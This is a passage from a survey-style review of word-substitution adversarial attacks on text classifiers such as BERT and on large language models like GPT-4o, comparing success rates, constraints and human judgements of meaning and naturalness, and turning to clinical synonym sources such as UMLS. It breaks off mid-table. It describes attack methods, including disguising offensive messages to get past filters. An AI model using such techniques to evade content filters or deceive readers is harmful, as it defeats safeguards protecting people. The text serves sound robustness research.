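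Xu and colleagues conclude that attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. HotFlip, an attack that uses the victim model's internals, did worse than TextFooler. Readers judged HotFlip's texts to be good paraphrases in only 13% of their answers and gave the original sentiment in 57%. In this test HotFlip used plain GloVe embeddings and TextFooler used counter-fitted ones, which may explain some of the difference.

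Morris and colleagues also tested whether people notice the alterations. They mixed original and TextFooler-altered film reviews and asked judges whether each was real or computer-altered. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They labelled 57.0% of the altered texts and 18.6% of the originals as computer-altered. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) print some of these judgements in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. Seven of ten judges suspected a review that described a film's "predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities", where the original had "predictable plot and paper thin supporting characters". Only one suspected a review in which "something really rather special" had become "something really rather singular", the same number as suspected the original.

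### Nine attacks and 378 readers

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger survey, with 378 adults and nine attacks. The attacks targeted versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained on film and business reviews. The texts had at most 50 words. Each participant read five altered and five original texts in mixed order, labelled the sentiment of each, answered questions about its grammar and clarity, and decided whether a computer had altered it. Participants then looked for the changed words in four more altered texts and compared them with their originals.

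Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that participants mislabelled 28.14% of the altered texts, but participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals. The attacks therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate on altered texts. Participants suspected alteration in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

Results differ greatly between attacks. The last column of the table shows readers' average answer to whether the altered text preserves the original's meaning, where 1 is "no", 2 is "somehow", 3 is "almost" and 4 is "yes".

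| Attack | Source of candidates | Correct label | Suspected | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA (a genetic attack) | Counter-fitted embeddings | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov (a greedy attack) | Counter-fitted embeddings | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of Alzantot's genetic attack | Counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
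| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model, word visible | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Zang and colleagues' attack | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model, word hidden | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model, word hidden | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

Validity, meaning that readers give the altered text its original label, is closely related to where an attack gets its candidate words. People labelled the altered texts about as accurately as the originals only for the four attacks that use counter-fitted embeddings. BAE and CLARE, which hide the original word when generating candidates and may therefore let in antonyms, do worst. People labelled their texts with 55.4% accuracy, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The attacks also use different filters, so the source of the candidates may not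 fully explain these results.

BAE also shows why testing only for naturalness can mislead. Readers suspected that its texts had been altered less often than they did with most other attacks, but they often misread the sentiment.

The genetic attack scored higher than TextFooler for preserving meaning here, but lower in the survey by Morris and colleagues. One likely reason is that Dyrmishi and colleagues selected texts so that every attack had a similar spread of small and large changes. In its original tests on IMDB, the genetic attack changed more than twice the share of words that TextFooler changed against BERT. The balanced selection makes the attacks easier to compare, but the resulting percentages do not describe each attack's typical output.

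Participants identified 45.28% of the altered words in the texts they suspected, and found 52.38% when they knew how many words to look for. Readers found texts with more altered words less clear and more suspicious, but labelled them no less accurately.

A more recent evaluation is even less favourable to candidates from masked language models. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes BeamAttack, which attacks misinformation classifiers by replacing words with a masked model's proposals and by deleting words. The attack did well on automatic measures in a shared competition, but human judges found that only 7% of its texts kept their meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsensical. The paper suggests that deletions may have caused much of the nonsense, so these figures are not a fair estimate for attacks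 that only substitute words. Nearly all the judged texts also came from attacks on a model trained to resist such attacks.

### Do grammar errors raise suspicion?

The results of Dyrmishi and colleagues probably show that grammar errors make readers more suspicious. The researchers conclude that errors have no such effect, and write that participants reported errors more often in texts they believed to be original.

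Participants suspected 44.6% of the altered texts for which they answered "yes" to the grammar question, 73.0% of those with "no" and 63.6% of those with "not sure". Dyrmishi and colleagues treat "yes" as a report of errors, but the question in their printed questionnaire is "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" should mean that the grammar is correct. If so, participants suspected a larger share of the texts they considered ungrammatical than of those they considered grammatical.

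Another part of the survey supports this reading. When participants saw each altered text beside its original, the question was whether the alteration had introduced grammar errors, and "yes" clearly meant errors. If "yes" had meant errors in both parts, attacks with many errors in one should tend to have many in the other. The reverse happened:

| Attack | "Yes" to the first question | "Yes" to the second question |
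|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 23.7% (lowest of nine) | 55.4% (highest) |
| CLARE | 53.8% (highest) | 16.4% (lowest) |

Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two columns is −0.91. The two parts used different texts, but that is unlikely to have reversed the ranking.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people noticed fewer errors as the number of altered words grew, while the program LanguageTool found more. The other reading, in which "yes" meant correct grammar, also resolves this conflict, because people and LanguageTool would then both have found more errors as substitutions increased.

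The participants' answers are public, so a reanalysis could answer this question. It would not prove that the errors themselves cause suspicion, because a bad substitution often makes a sentence both ungrammatical and hard to understand. Clarity was even more strongly linked to suspicion. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the rate for the original texts.

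### Degrees of suspicion

A yes-or-no question doesn't show how sure readers are, so Tonni and colleagues collected 3,715 ratings of short reviews of films, from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They tested the genetic attack, TextFooler, BAE and an attack that misspells words. The originals averaged 2.05 and the altered texts 2.42, so readers leaned towards thinking that both were written by a person and unaltered. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 2.24 and those altered by the genetic attack 2.23, and neither average differed significantly from that of the originals.

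The share of suspicious texts depends heavily on where one draws the line.

| Ratings that count as suspicion | Originals | All altered texts | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 17% | 27% | 21% |
| 2 to 5 | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Tonni and colleagues note that 71% is closer than 27% to the 60.33% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. However, the rule that produces the 71% also classifies 61% of the originals as suspicious, compared with 21.43% in the earlier survey. The gap between altered and original texts is a better measure because it allows for readers who suspect everything. This gap is ten percentage points under either rule, and only four for TextFooler. It was 38 points in the survey by Morris and colleagues, which used TextFooler on the same kind of review.

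Results also differ on which attack is more noticeable. Dyrmishi and colleagues found BAE less suspicious than TextFooler, but Tonni and colleagues found it more suspicious and could not explain the difference.

Readers' expectations may explain part of the disagreement about the level of suspicion. Four-fifths of the texts in the study by Tonni and colleagues were altered, but the instructions did not mention this. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers told participants that most of the texts were altered. The average suspicion rating rose from 2.05 to 2.42 for original texts and from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered ones, so the warning made readers more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart.

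Automatic scores are a poor substitute for these ratings. Tonni and colleagues compared suspicion with eleven measures of similarity between the original and altered texts, including BERTScore, and found correlations between −0.14 and 0.02. A model they trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of 0.52. They added an earlier check based on such a model to TextFooler and applied the modified attack to texts the model had rated especially suspicious. In 18 of 23 pairs, most judges thought the text from the modified attack looked more like human writing.

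Alterations may be harder to notice in long documents, because readers have far more text to check than in a 20-word film review. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) describes attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, on language models that review academic papers. The altered papers received higher scores, and people had difficulty identifying them and locating the altered paragraphs.

### Substitutions written by people

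People might make better substitutions than programs do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on 170 IMDB reviews. The crowdworkers could replace single words but not add or delete any. A web page coloured the words by their importance to the model and showed the model's new prediction after each change.

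The crowdworkers fooled the model on 86% of the reviews when they could use any words, but on 48.8% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Researchers with experience in language processing did even worse.

Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results. Only 58% of the successful human-written texts kept their original sentiment.

| Author of the substitutions | Success rate | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Average queries |
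|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Zang and colleagues' attack | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 |

The last column covers only successful texts that kept their sentiment. Among these, the human-written texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any program. Mozes and colleagues emphasise how few queries people needed, but they did not count the queries used to colour the words, about one per word. For a 200-word review, these would add about 200 queries, though the total would still be lower than any program's.

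The low figure for people suggests that it is hard to fool a good classifier with single-word changes while keeping the meaning, even for someone who understands the text. It does not prove that good substitutions are rare, because the crowdworkers had to try at least 15 changes per review and may have accepted a change of sentiment when nothing else worked. They also could not search thousands of versions, as a program can.

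The programs' high figures should also be read with caution, because a text can keep its sentiment while its meaning changes. One review called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", Zang and colleagues' attack changed it to "deepest", and a crowdworker changed it to "simplest" and also replaced another word. Raters still considered all three versions clearly negative, presumably because of the rest of the review. Text length may therefore also explain why BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of texts here but only 55.4% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, who used much shorter texts.

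The same distinction reconciles much of the evidence on TextFooler. Readers usually assign its texts the original sentiment (86% to 93% of the time in three of the four studies that measured this), although they are unsure whether the meaning is the same. Most of these texts are therefore valid tests of a sentiment classifier, but fewer are valid for a task such as SNLI, where the label depends on exact meaning.

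### Does an attack need to look natural?

Some researchers have adopted the goal of imperceptible changes from work on images. In text, this can only mean that readers do not realise a word has been replaced.

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should start from what real attackers want. Tonni and colleagues give their example of someone who wants to get an offensive message past a web filter. The message must still offend, but its readers may know that the sender has disguised it. The same is true of the pirated books mentioned earlier. Chen and colleagues therefore propose simple rule-based attacks that put the attacker's practical goals first.

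Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that many harmful texts have to deceive a person after passing the filter. A phishing email with odd vocabulary may put off its target, and a fake news story loses its force if the alteration changes a politician's name to "Donald Hobo". Tonni and colleagues give the further example of fake reviews, which fail if customers dismiss them as computer-generated. They also point out that security training teaches people to look for errors in suspicious emails.

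Both sides require the altered text to keep its meaning, so they disagree less than it seems. An insult that is no longer insulting is useless to its sender, however natural it looks. Validity is therefore necessary in all these cases, while naturalness matters only if the attacker needs to deceive the reader. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the use, and ask researchers to state which system and attacker they have in mind.

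An attacker who does not need the text to read naturally has less reason to use synonyms. Misspellings or symbols in place of letters can disguise a word from the classifier while leaving it readable to people. They also avoid the problem of synonyms that have the wrong sense in context, although spell-checkers can catch them.

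## How often do attacks succeed when the constraints are strict?

Attacks succeed far less often under strict constraints. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until readers agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning. Depending on the dataset, the success rate against BERT was 85.0% to 95.1% before the change and 5.3% to 14.8% after it. Their stricter attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's candidate words and greedy search but raises both similarity thresholds and adds the grammar checker LanguageTool.

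### Thresholds from human ratings

Morris and colleagues set the word-level threshold first. They showed crowdworkers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and chose 0.9 as the minimum. They kept that value fixed and ran the attack at five passage-level thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. For each threshold, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the meaning was the same.

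The encoder in this survey was a BERT model fine-tuned to measure similarity, whereas Chiang and Lee write that TFAdjusted uses the Universal Sentence Encoder. Two encoders can give the same pair of texts different scores, so the human ratings don't support the 0.98 threshold when it is used with another encoder.

The table compares the two attacks. Meaning ratings run from 1 to 5, and Morris and colleagues collected them only for the reviews.

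| Dataset | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | | |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | | |

The altered texts also became harder to detect. Judges told real reviews from altered ones with 58.8% accuracy, down from 69.2% with TextFooler.

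The ratings average about 4 partly because Morris and colleagues chose the thresholds at which raters agreed. Even with an average of 4, most readers might still reject some of the texts.

Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on short film reviews. TextFooler fooled BERT in nine of them, and TFAdjusted did so in one. Several of TextFooler's successes were clearly unfair because the edits changed the meaning of the review. It changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", and "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". After edits like these, the classifier may well be right to change its answer.

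The strict constraints also ruled out at least one reasonable substitution. TextFooler had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept, but TFAdjusted failed to fool BERT on that review. Its one success changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits" in another review. BERT's confidence was already low there, and its prediction moved only from 60.8% negative to 56.9% positive.

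### Which constraint lowers the success rate?

Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's three constraints one at a time and attacked BERT again.

| Constraint removed | Yelp | IMDB | MR | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Word similarity | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |
| Passage similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
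| Grammar checker | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |

(The two tables in the paper give slightly different rates for MultiNLI, 14.8% and 14.3%.)

The word-level threshold had by far the largest effect. Without it, the attack regained most of its success, and on IMDB it did slightly better than TextFooler despite a passage-level threshold of 0.98. Removing the passage-level threshold raised success rates by 18 to 31 percentage points. Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

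A minimum word similarity of 0.9 leaves most words with few candidates. In the worked example with invented scores, the closest neighbour of "clever" was "smart", at 0.86. TFAdjusted would reject "smart", "cunning" and "wily", leaving no replacement for "clever", the most important word in the review.

The ablation therefore shows which constraint restricts the search most, but not which one best separates good substitutions from bad ones. Morris and colleagues did not ask people to rate the texts from the three looser variants. Chiang and Lee's tests suggest that the word-level threshold identifies synonyms poorly, because inflected forms of a word score higher than its synonyms.

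### Search methods under equal constraints

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than the genetic attack had achieved. TextFooler's greedy search may have been better, but the two attacks also had different constraints. For instance, TextFooler accepted words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. To separate the effect of the search from that of the constraints, Morris and colleagues ran both searches on the same 1,000 short film reviews, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with TFAdjusted's.

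| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's published success rate was higher because its constraints were looser. Changing the search moved the success rate by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80. The genetic search used at least 40 times as many queries.

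TextFooler's success rate on these reviews is 91.1% here but 86.6% in the earlier comparison. The 86.6% probably comes from Jin and colleagues' paper, since it matches the rate calculated from their published accuracies, and the 91.1% probably comes from a new run in TextAttack.

Yoo and colleagues made a broader comparison with three combinations of candidates and constraints, all of which included a part-of-speech filter. Embedding neighbours also had to pass thresholds on word similarity and BERTScore. Besides the filter, HowNet candidates had to pass only the BERTScore threshold, and WordNet candidates only a threshold on the Universal Sentence Encoder's score. The table shows success rates against BERT on short film reviews.

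| Search | Embedding neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 54.0% | 53.6% |
| Greedy, best change anywhere in the text | 20.6% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Beam search, 8 versions kept | 21.8% | 65.8% | 81.2% |
| Genetic | 21.8% | 65.6% | 80.0% |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 65.4% | 82.4% |

Beam search works like the second greedy search but keeps the eight best versions at each step instead of one. Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang and colleagues used in their HowNet attack, moves a population of texts towards the best versions found so far.

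The same greedy search succeeded on 20.6%, 59.4% or 78.6% of the reviews, depending on which replacements it could make. Researchers therefore can't rank searches by success rates from papers that used different candidates or constraints. To compare searches, they have to run them on the same candidates, with the same constraints, against the same model. Yoo and colleagues point out that one earlier paper claimed to beat the genetic attack with a method that had no constraints on meaning.

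The choice of search matters more when the constraints allow many replacements. With HowNet, the five searches differ by almost 29 percentage points, but with embedding neighbours they differ by less than five. When few altered texts are allowed, even a simple search tends to find those that fool the model.

This pattern led Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, to object to strict constraints. They built an attack based on numerical optimisation and compared it with TextAttack's benchmarks. The new attack brought no improvement with constraints and only a slight one without them. Simple rules that picked nearest neighbours without querying the victim model had substantial success with constraints and nearly complete success without them, using about a tenth of the queries. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the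 constraints too strict for meaningful research on attacks.

This complaint is reasonable for someone who wants to compare search methods, but it does not make the texts from looser attacks fair adversarial examples. If few fair examples exist, a good search should find only a few.

### Is BERT robust to genuine synonyms?

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue that attacks succeed mainly by feeding the model bad text. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on AG's News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. For each attack, they showed crowdworkers 100 word replacements, each highlighted in an 11-word fragment of the text. The workers rated how much they agreed that the replacement preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Hauser and colleagues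 counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was at least 5 (somewhat agree).

| Attack | Average rating | Replacements rated as valid | Success rate, AG's News | Success rate, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | 14.3% | 31.5% |

The ratings of PWWS support Chiang and Lee's finding about word senses. When workers saw only the two words, PWWS scored 3.83, almost as high as TextFooler's 3.88. When they saw the words in context, its score dropped to 2.70, presumably because many of the WordNet synonyms matched the wrong sense.

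Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an altered text valid only if every replacement in it is valid. They estimate the share of such texts as

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words and q is the probability that a single replacement is valid. For TextFooler, q is 0.24. A text with one replacement is therefore valid with a probability of 24%, a text with two with 5.8%, and a text with three with 1.4%. Across all lengths, the estimate is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

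The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but believe the estimates are, if anything, too high. One of their reasons is that readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each would be acceptable alone.

The estimates may also be too low, because some texts probably contain many words with good synonyms and others hardly any. If q is 0.48 in half of the texts and 0 in the other half, the average is still 0.24, but 11.5% of the texts with two replacements are valid instead of 5.8%. A survey of whole texts would avoid the assumption.

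The test is also stricter than the usual standard of validity, since a review can keep its original label even if some of the new words are not synonyms. The 4% is the share of the attack's successes in which every new word is a synonym, and the other 96% may still include useful tests of a sentiment classifier.

Hauser and colleagues also tightened the constraints by making TextFooler's passage-level check always compare the altered text with the original, not with the previous version.

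| Minimum word similarity | Minimum passage similarity | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, compared with the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

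In its original form, the passage-level check lowered TextFooler's success rate by no more than four percentage points. When the check used the same threshold but compared against the original text, the rate fell by 64 points on AG's News and 42 on Yelp. Much of the published success rate therefore depended on which text the code used for the comparison.

When Hauser and colleagues also required a word similarity of at least 0.5 from the other attacks, success rates on AG's News fell to 16.4% for PWWS, 20.7% for BERT-Attack and 0.3% for BAE. TextFooler has an advantage in this comparison because it already had this constraint and takes its candidate words from the same embeddings that the constraint uses.

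Hauser and colleagues consider the thresholds of Morris and colleagues too strict, because a threshold set where the average rating is high enough also excludes many acceptable replacements with lower scores. In Hauser and colleagues' own survey, the chance that workers accepted a replacement rose steeply with both similarity scores. Chiang and Lee found that the scores barely separate good replacements from bad, but the hardest part of their test was telling synonyms from closely related words. Hauser and colleagues pooled the replacements of four attacks, including many unrelated words from BAE. Both findings can hold, because the scores can help detect unrelated words and still be nearly useless for telling synonyms from closely related words.

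#### What the low success rates leave open

TFAdjusted's success rates may still be too high, because some of its successes contain wrong verb forms that the grammar checker missed. If many do, genuine synonyms fool BERT even less often than 5% to 15% of the time.

However, the strict thresholds exclude good synonyms that might also fool the model, such as "presentable" for "passable". An attack that searched all the words a careful reader would accept might succeed more often than TFAdjusted. The experiments therefore show that BERT resists most of the replacements that pass these particular filters, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title of Hauser and colleagues' paper. Part of their case also rests on a model they retrained on altered texts as a defence, so that part does not apply to ordinary BERT.

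Fair adversarial examples are real errors, even when there are few of them. Changing "film" to "films" should not turn a negative review into a positive one. These errors can also be numerous compared with a good model's normal error rate. If BERT classifies 97% of Yelp reviews correctly and TFAdjusted overturns 5.3% of those, the error rate rises from 3% to about 8%. Hauser and colleagues argue that a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples and a good analysis would be much more valuable than 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

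On AG's News, the words that TextFooler replaced had a median of 736 occurrences in the training data, and their replacements had a median of 18. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. On AG's News, 67% of the original words had their highest relative frequency in texts with the correct label, but only 25% of the replacements did. BERT seems to fail partly because its training data contains few examples of the new word, mostly in texts of another class. A rare but good synonym could cause the same problem.

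### Attacks on newer models

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 report high success rates against both BERT and large language models, but with constraints much looser than TFAdjusted's.

SEP-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, tries up to ten altered texts on the victim model and may change at most 15% of the words in each. Against BERT, it succeeded on 58.8% of AG's News texts, 70.2% of short film reviews, 93.0% of Yelp reviews and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. Against the language models Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5, its success rates were between 32.3% and 41.6% on AG's News and between 64% and 73% on Yelp. In a test on 100 Yelp reviews, it also fooled Alibaba Cloud's commercial sentiment service on 64.1% and Google Cloud's on 75.3%.

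Liu and colleagues report no check on sentence similarity or grammar and no survey of readers. Their examples show why both are needed. In a news text, "employers' organisation" became "employing organisms". In a restaurant review, "great pho" became "whopping pho". In a film review, "an engaging story" became "an implicate story" and "good performances" became "adequate performances". The last change weakens the praise, so a less positive prediction may be correct.

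Their comparison with older attacks also depends on the number of queries allowed. They report a 7.1% success rate for TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, whereas Jin and colleagues' figures give 85.0%. The older attacks had only 100 queries per text, so on a typical IMDB review TextFooler would have used them all before it finished ranking the words.

LBA, the hard-label attack of Guo and colleagues, had success rates between 78.0% and 99.6% against BERT. With 50 queries per short film review and 200 per Yelp review, it also fooled language models. The rates on the short reviews were about 90% for LLaMA 2, 97% for Vicuna and 72% for GPT-4o, and on Yelp about 63%, 75% and 51%. (The version that Guo and colleagues list as GPT-4o is a variant of the smaller GPT-4o mini.)

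Guo and colleagues asked people to check the texts that had fooled BERT. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts from each of two datasets, and gave the original sentiment 90.6% of the time on IMDB but only 70.4% on the short reviews. Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so a fair number of the short reviews probably no longer had a clear sentiment. The results would be easier to interpret if the volunteers had also labelled the unaltered texts.

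Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as a second judge, and it labeled both the originals and the altered texts. On short reviews, it labeled 91.5% of the originals correctly and 66.2% of the altered texts. The difference was much smaller on AG's News, at 89.4% and 87.4%. However, GPT-4o reported that it fully understood only 15.5% of the altered news texts, so a text can keep its topic and still be largely garbled.

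The third attack addresses a problem specific to language models, which may answer "happy" when asked to choose from a list of six emotions that contains only "joy". In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore sort 50 texts and the model's answers into three broad groups and train a small classifier to predict the group. Their attack, TDOA, replaces words until this classifier changes its prediction, then sends the result to the victim model. They tested it on tweets classified by six emotions and film reviews classified by five grades of sentiment. With one query per text, TDOA succeeded on 32.0% to 40.8% of texts against GPT-4o and about 50% against GPT-4.1. With five queries, it succeeded on 56.1% to 63.7% against GPT-4o and 75.2% to 80.7% against GPT-4.1.

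TDOA stops searching when the small classifier's label changes or the sentence similarity drops to 0.94 or below, so the final text may fall short of that threshold. The average similarity was about 0.97. More importantly, Wang and colleagues count any change of label as a success. With five grades of sentiment, a slightly stronger or weaker synonym can justify changing a review's label from "positive" to "very positive". If the model's labels aren't restricted to a fixed set, even a change from "joy" to "happy" would count.

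| Attack | Models attacked | Constraints enforced | Success rate | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | BERT | At most 15% of words changed | 58.8–99.1% | None reported |
| SEP-Attack | Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-3.5 | At most 15% of words changed | 32.3–72.9% | None reported |
| LBA | BERT | Part-of-speech filter at the start | 78.0–99.6% | Original label in 70.4% (MR) and 90.6% (IMDB) of answers |
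| LBA | LLaMA 2, Vicuna, GPT-4o | Part-of-speech filter at the start | About 51–97% | None reported |
| TDOA, one query | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Search stops at a similarity of 0.94 | 32.0–50.8% | None reported |
| TDOA, five queries | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Search stops at a similarity of 0.94 | 56.1–80.7% | None reported |

Word changes can still alter the answers of models much larger than BERT, but these results do not establish how often genuine synonyms do so, because none of the three attacks enforces constraints close to TFAdjusted's. The tested models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current systems. Running TFAdjusted on a current model and having people judge every successful attack would give a more useful estimate.

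*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) shows that an unchecked result can be misleading. The study used the language model Qwen 2.5 to grade short answers to school science questions, then altered the answers by, for example, adding typing errors, inserting words or replacing words with random synonyms. Synonym replacement reduced grading accuracy the most. This tested ordinary robustness and was not an attack, since the study did not search for the most harmful replacements.

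Deng and colleagues examined two answers that the model marked as correct before the replacement and incorrect afterwards. In the first, a pupil's answer about a circuit changed from "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off", and the model was right to reject it. The second answer explained that topaz is the hardest mineral in a test because "none of the scratching materials" could mark it. The replacement changed that phrase to "none others them same materials". The model rejected this answer too, but its explanation wrongly stated that the pupil had named quartz.

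Two cases are too few to tell how many of the apparent errors came from bad replacements. But paraphrasing the answers barely affected the grading or slightly improved it, so the model seems to handle new wording as long as the meaning stays the same.

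## Do embedding neighbours or medical ontologies find better clinical synonyms?

An attack on a clinical model has to replace the names of symptoms, diseases and drugs, and a loose synonym does more harm there than in a film review. Replacing "fever" with "chills" gives the patient a different symptom. An attacker can look for candidates in word embeddings trained on medical text, or in a medical ontology, which is a curated catalogue of medical concepts and their names. Most embedding neighbours of a medical term are not synonyms. An ontology's names are more reliable, but it lacks many of the words that doctors and patients use.

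### How an ontology groups names

The US National Library of Medicine merges medical vocabularies into one catalogue, the Metathesaurus of its Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). The May 2026 edition has about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies, according to the library's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026).

Every concept in the Metathesaurus has an identifier, the letter C followed by seven digits, and all names with the same meaning share it. The National Library of Medicine's *Unique Identifiers in the Metathesaurus* gives the example of headache, C0018681. Other identifiers distinguish variants of a name, exact spellings, and each appearance of a spelling in a source vocabulary. An attacker mainly needs the concept identifier, because any two names that share it should be synonyms.

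According to Powell, Srinivasan and colleagues' *Tracking Meaning Over Time in the UMLS Metathesaurus*, the Metathesaurus editors treat two terms as synonyms if the vast majority of biomedical professionals would find any difference between them inconsequential. This is a sensible standard for notes that doctors write for other doctors, but it does not guarantee that a patient would recognise both terms.

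Some of the source vocabularies are also useful on their own. SNOMED CT covers the findings, disorders and procedures that appear in health records. RxNorm covers drugs. It gives an ingredient and its brand names separate identifiers and links them, so a program has to follow those links to get from "acetaminophen" to "Tylenol".

MeSH (Medical Subject Headings), which the National Library of Medicine uses to index journal articles, needs more care. Each record has a heading and a list of entry terms, which are alternative names that lead a searcher to the same articles. The library warns that entry terms are not always strict synonyms. MeSH sorts the terms in each record into concepts, and only terms in the same concept are strict synonyms. The table shows three records from the library's *Concept Structure in MeSH*.

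| Heading | Strict synonyms | Narrower concepts in the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | enlarged heart; heart enlargement | cardiac hypertrophy; heart hypertrophy |
| Aspirin | acetylsalicylic acid; 2-(acetyloxy)benzoic acid | Solprin; Ecotrin |
| Exercise | exercise, physical | aerobic exercise; isometric exercise |

An attack that uses every entry term as a synonym may change "exercise" to "isometric exercise" or "aspirin" to "Ecotrin", a brand of coated aspirin. Both changes add information, and an attack can avoid them by substituting only terms that belong to the same concept.

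### Looking up "fever"

An ontology lookup has three steps.

1. A program finds the medical terms in the text. In "The patient developed fever overnight", it should find "fever".
2. It assigns the term to a concept, which is called entity linking. This is easy for "fever" and much harder for an abbreviation with several meanings.
3. It lists the concept's other names in the language of the text. In UMLS, the names for fever include "pyrexia" and "febrile".

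The language check in the third step matters because only 61.2% of the names in UMLS are English, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Statistics* for the first edition of 2025.

An embedding lookup returns the nearest neighbours of "fever" without using concepts. In *Lexicon Development for COVID-19-related Concepts Using Open-source Word Embedding Sources*, Parikh, Davoudi and colleagues (2021) did this with seven sets of embeddings. The table puts some of the words they mention into the example sentence, assuming a coarse part-of-speech filter that makes no tagging mistakes.

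| Word | Relation to "fever" | "The patient developed … overnight" | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
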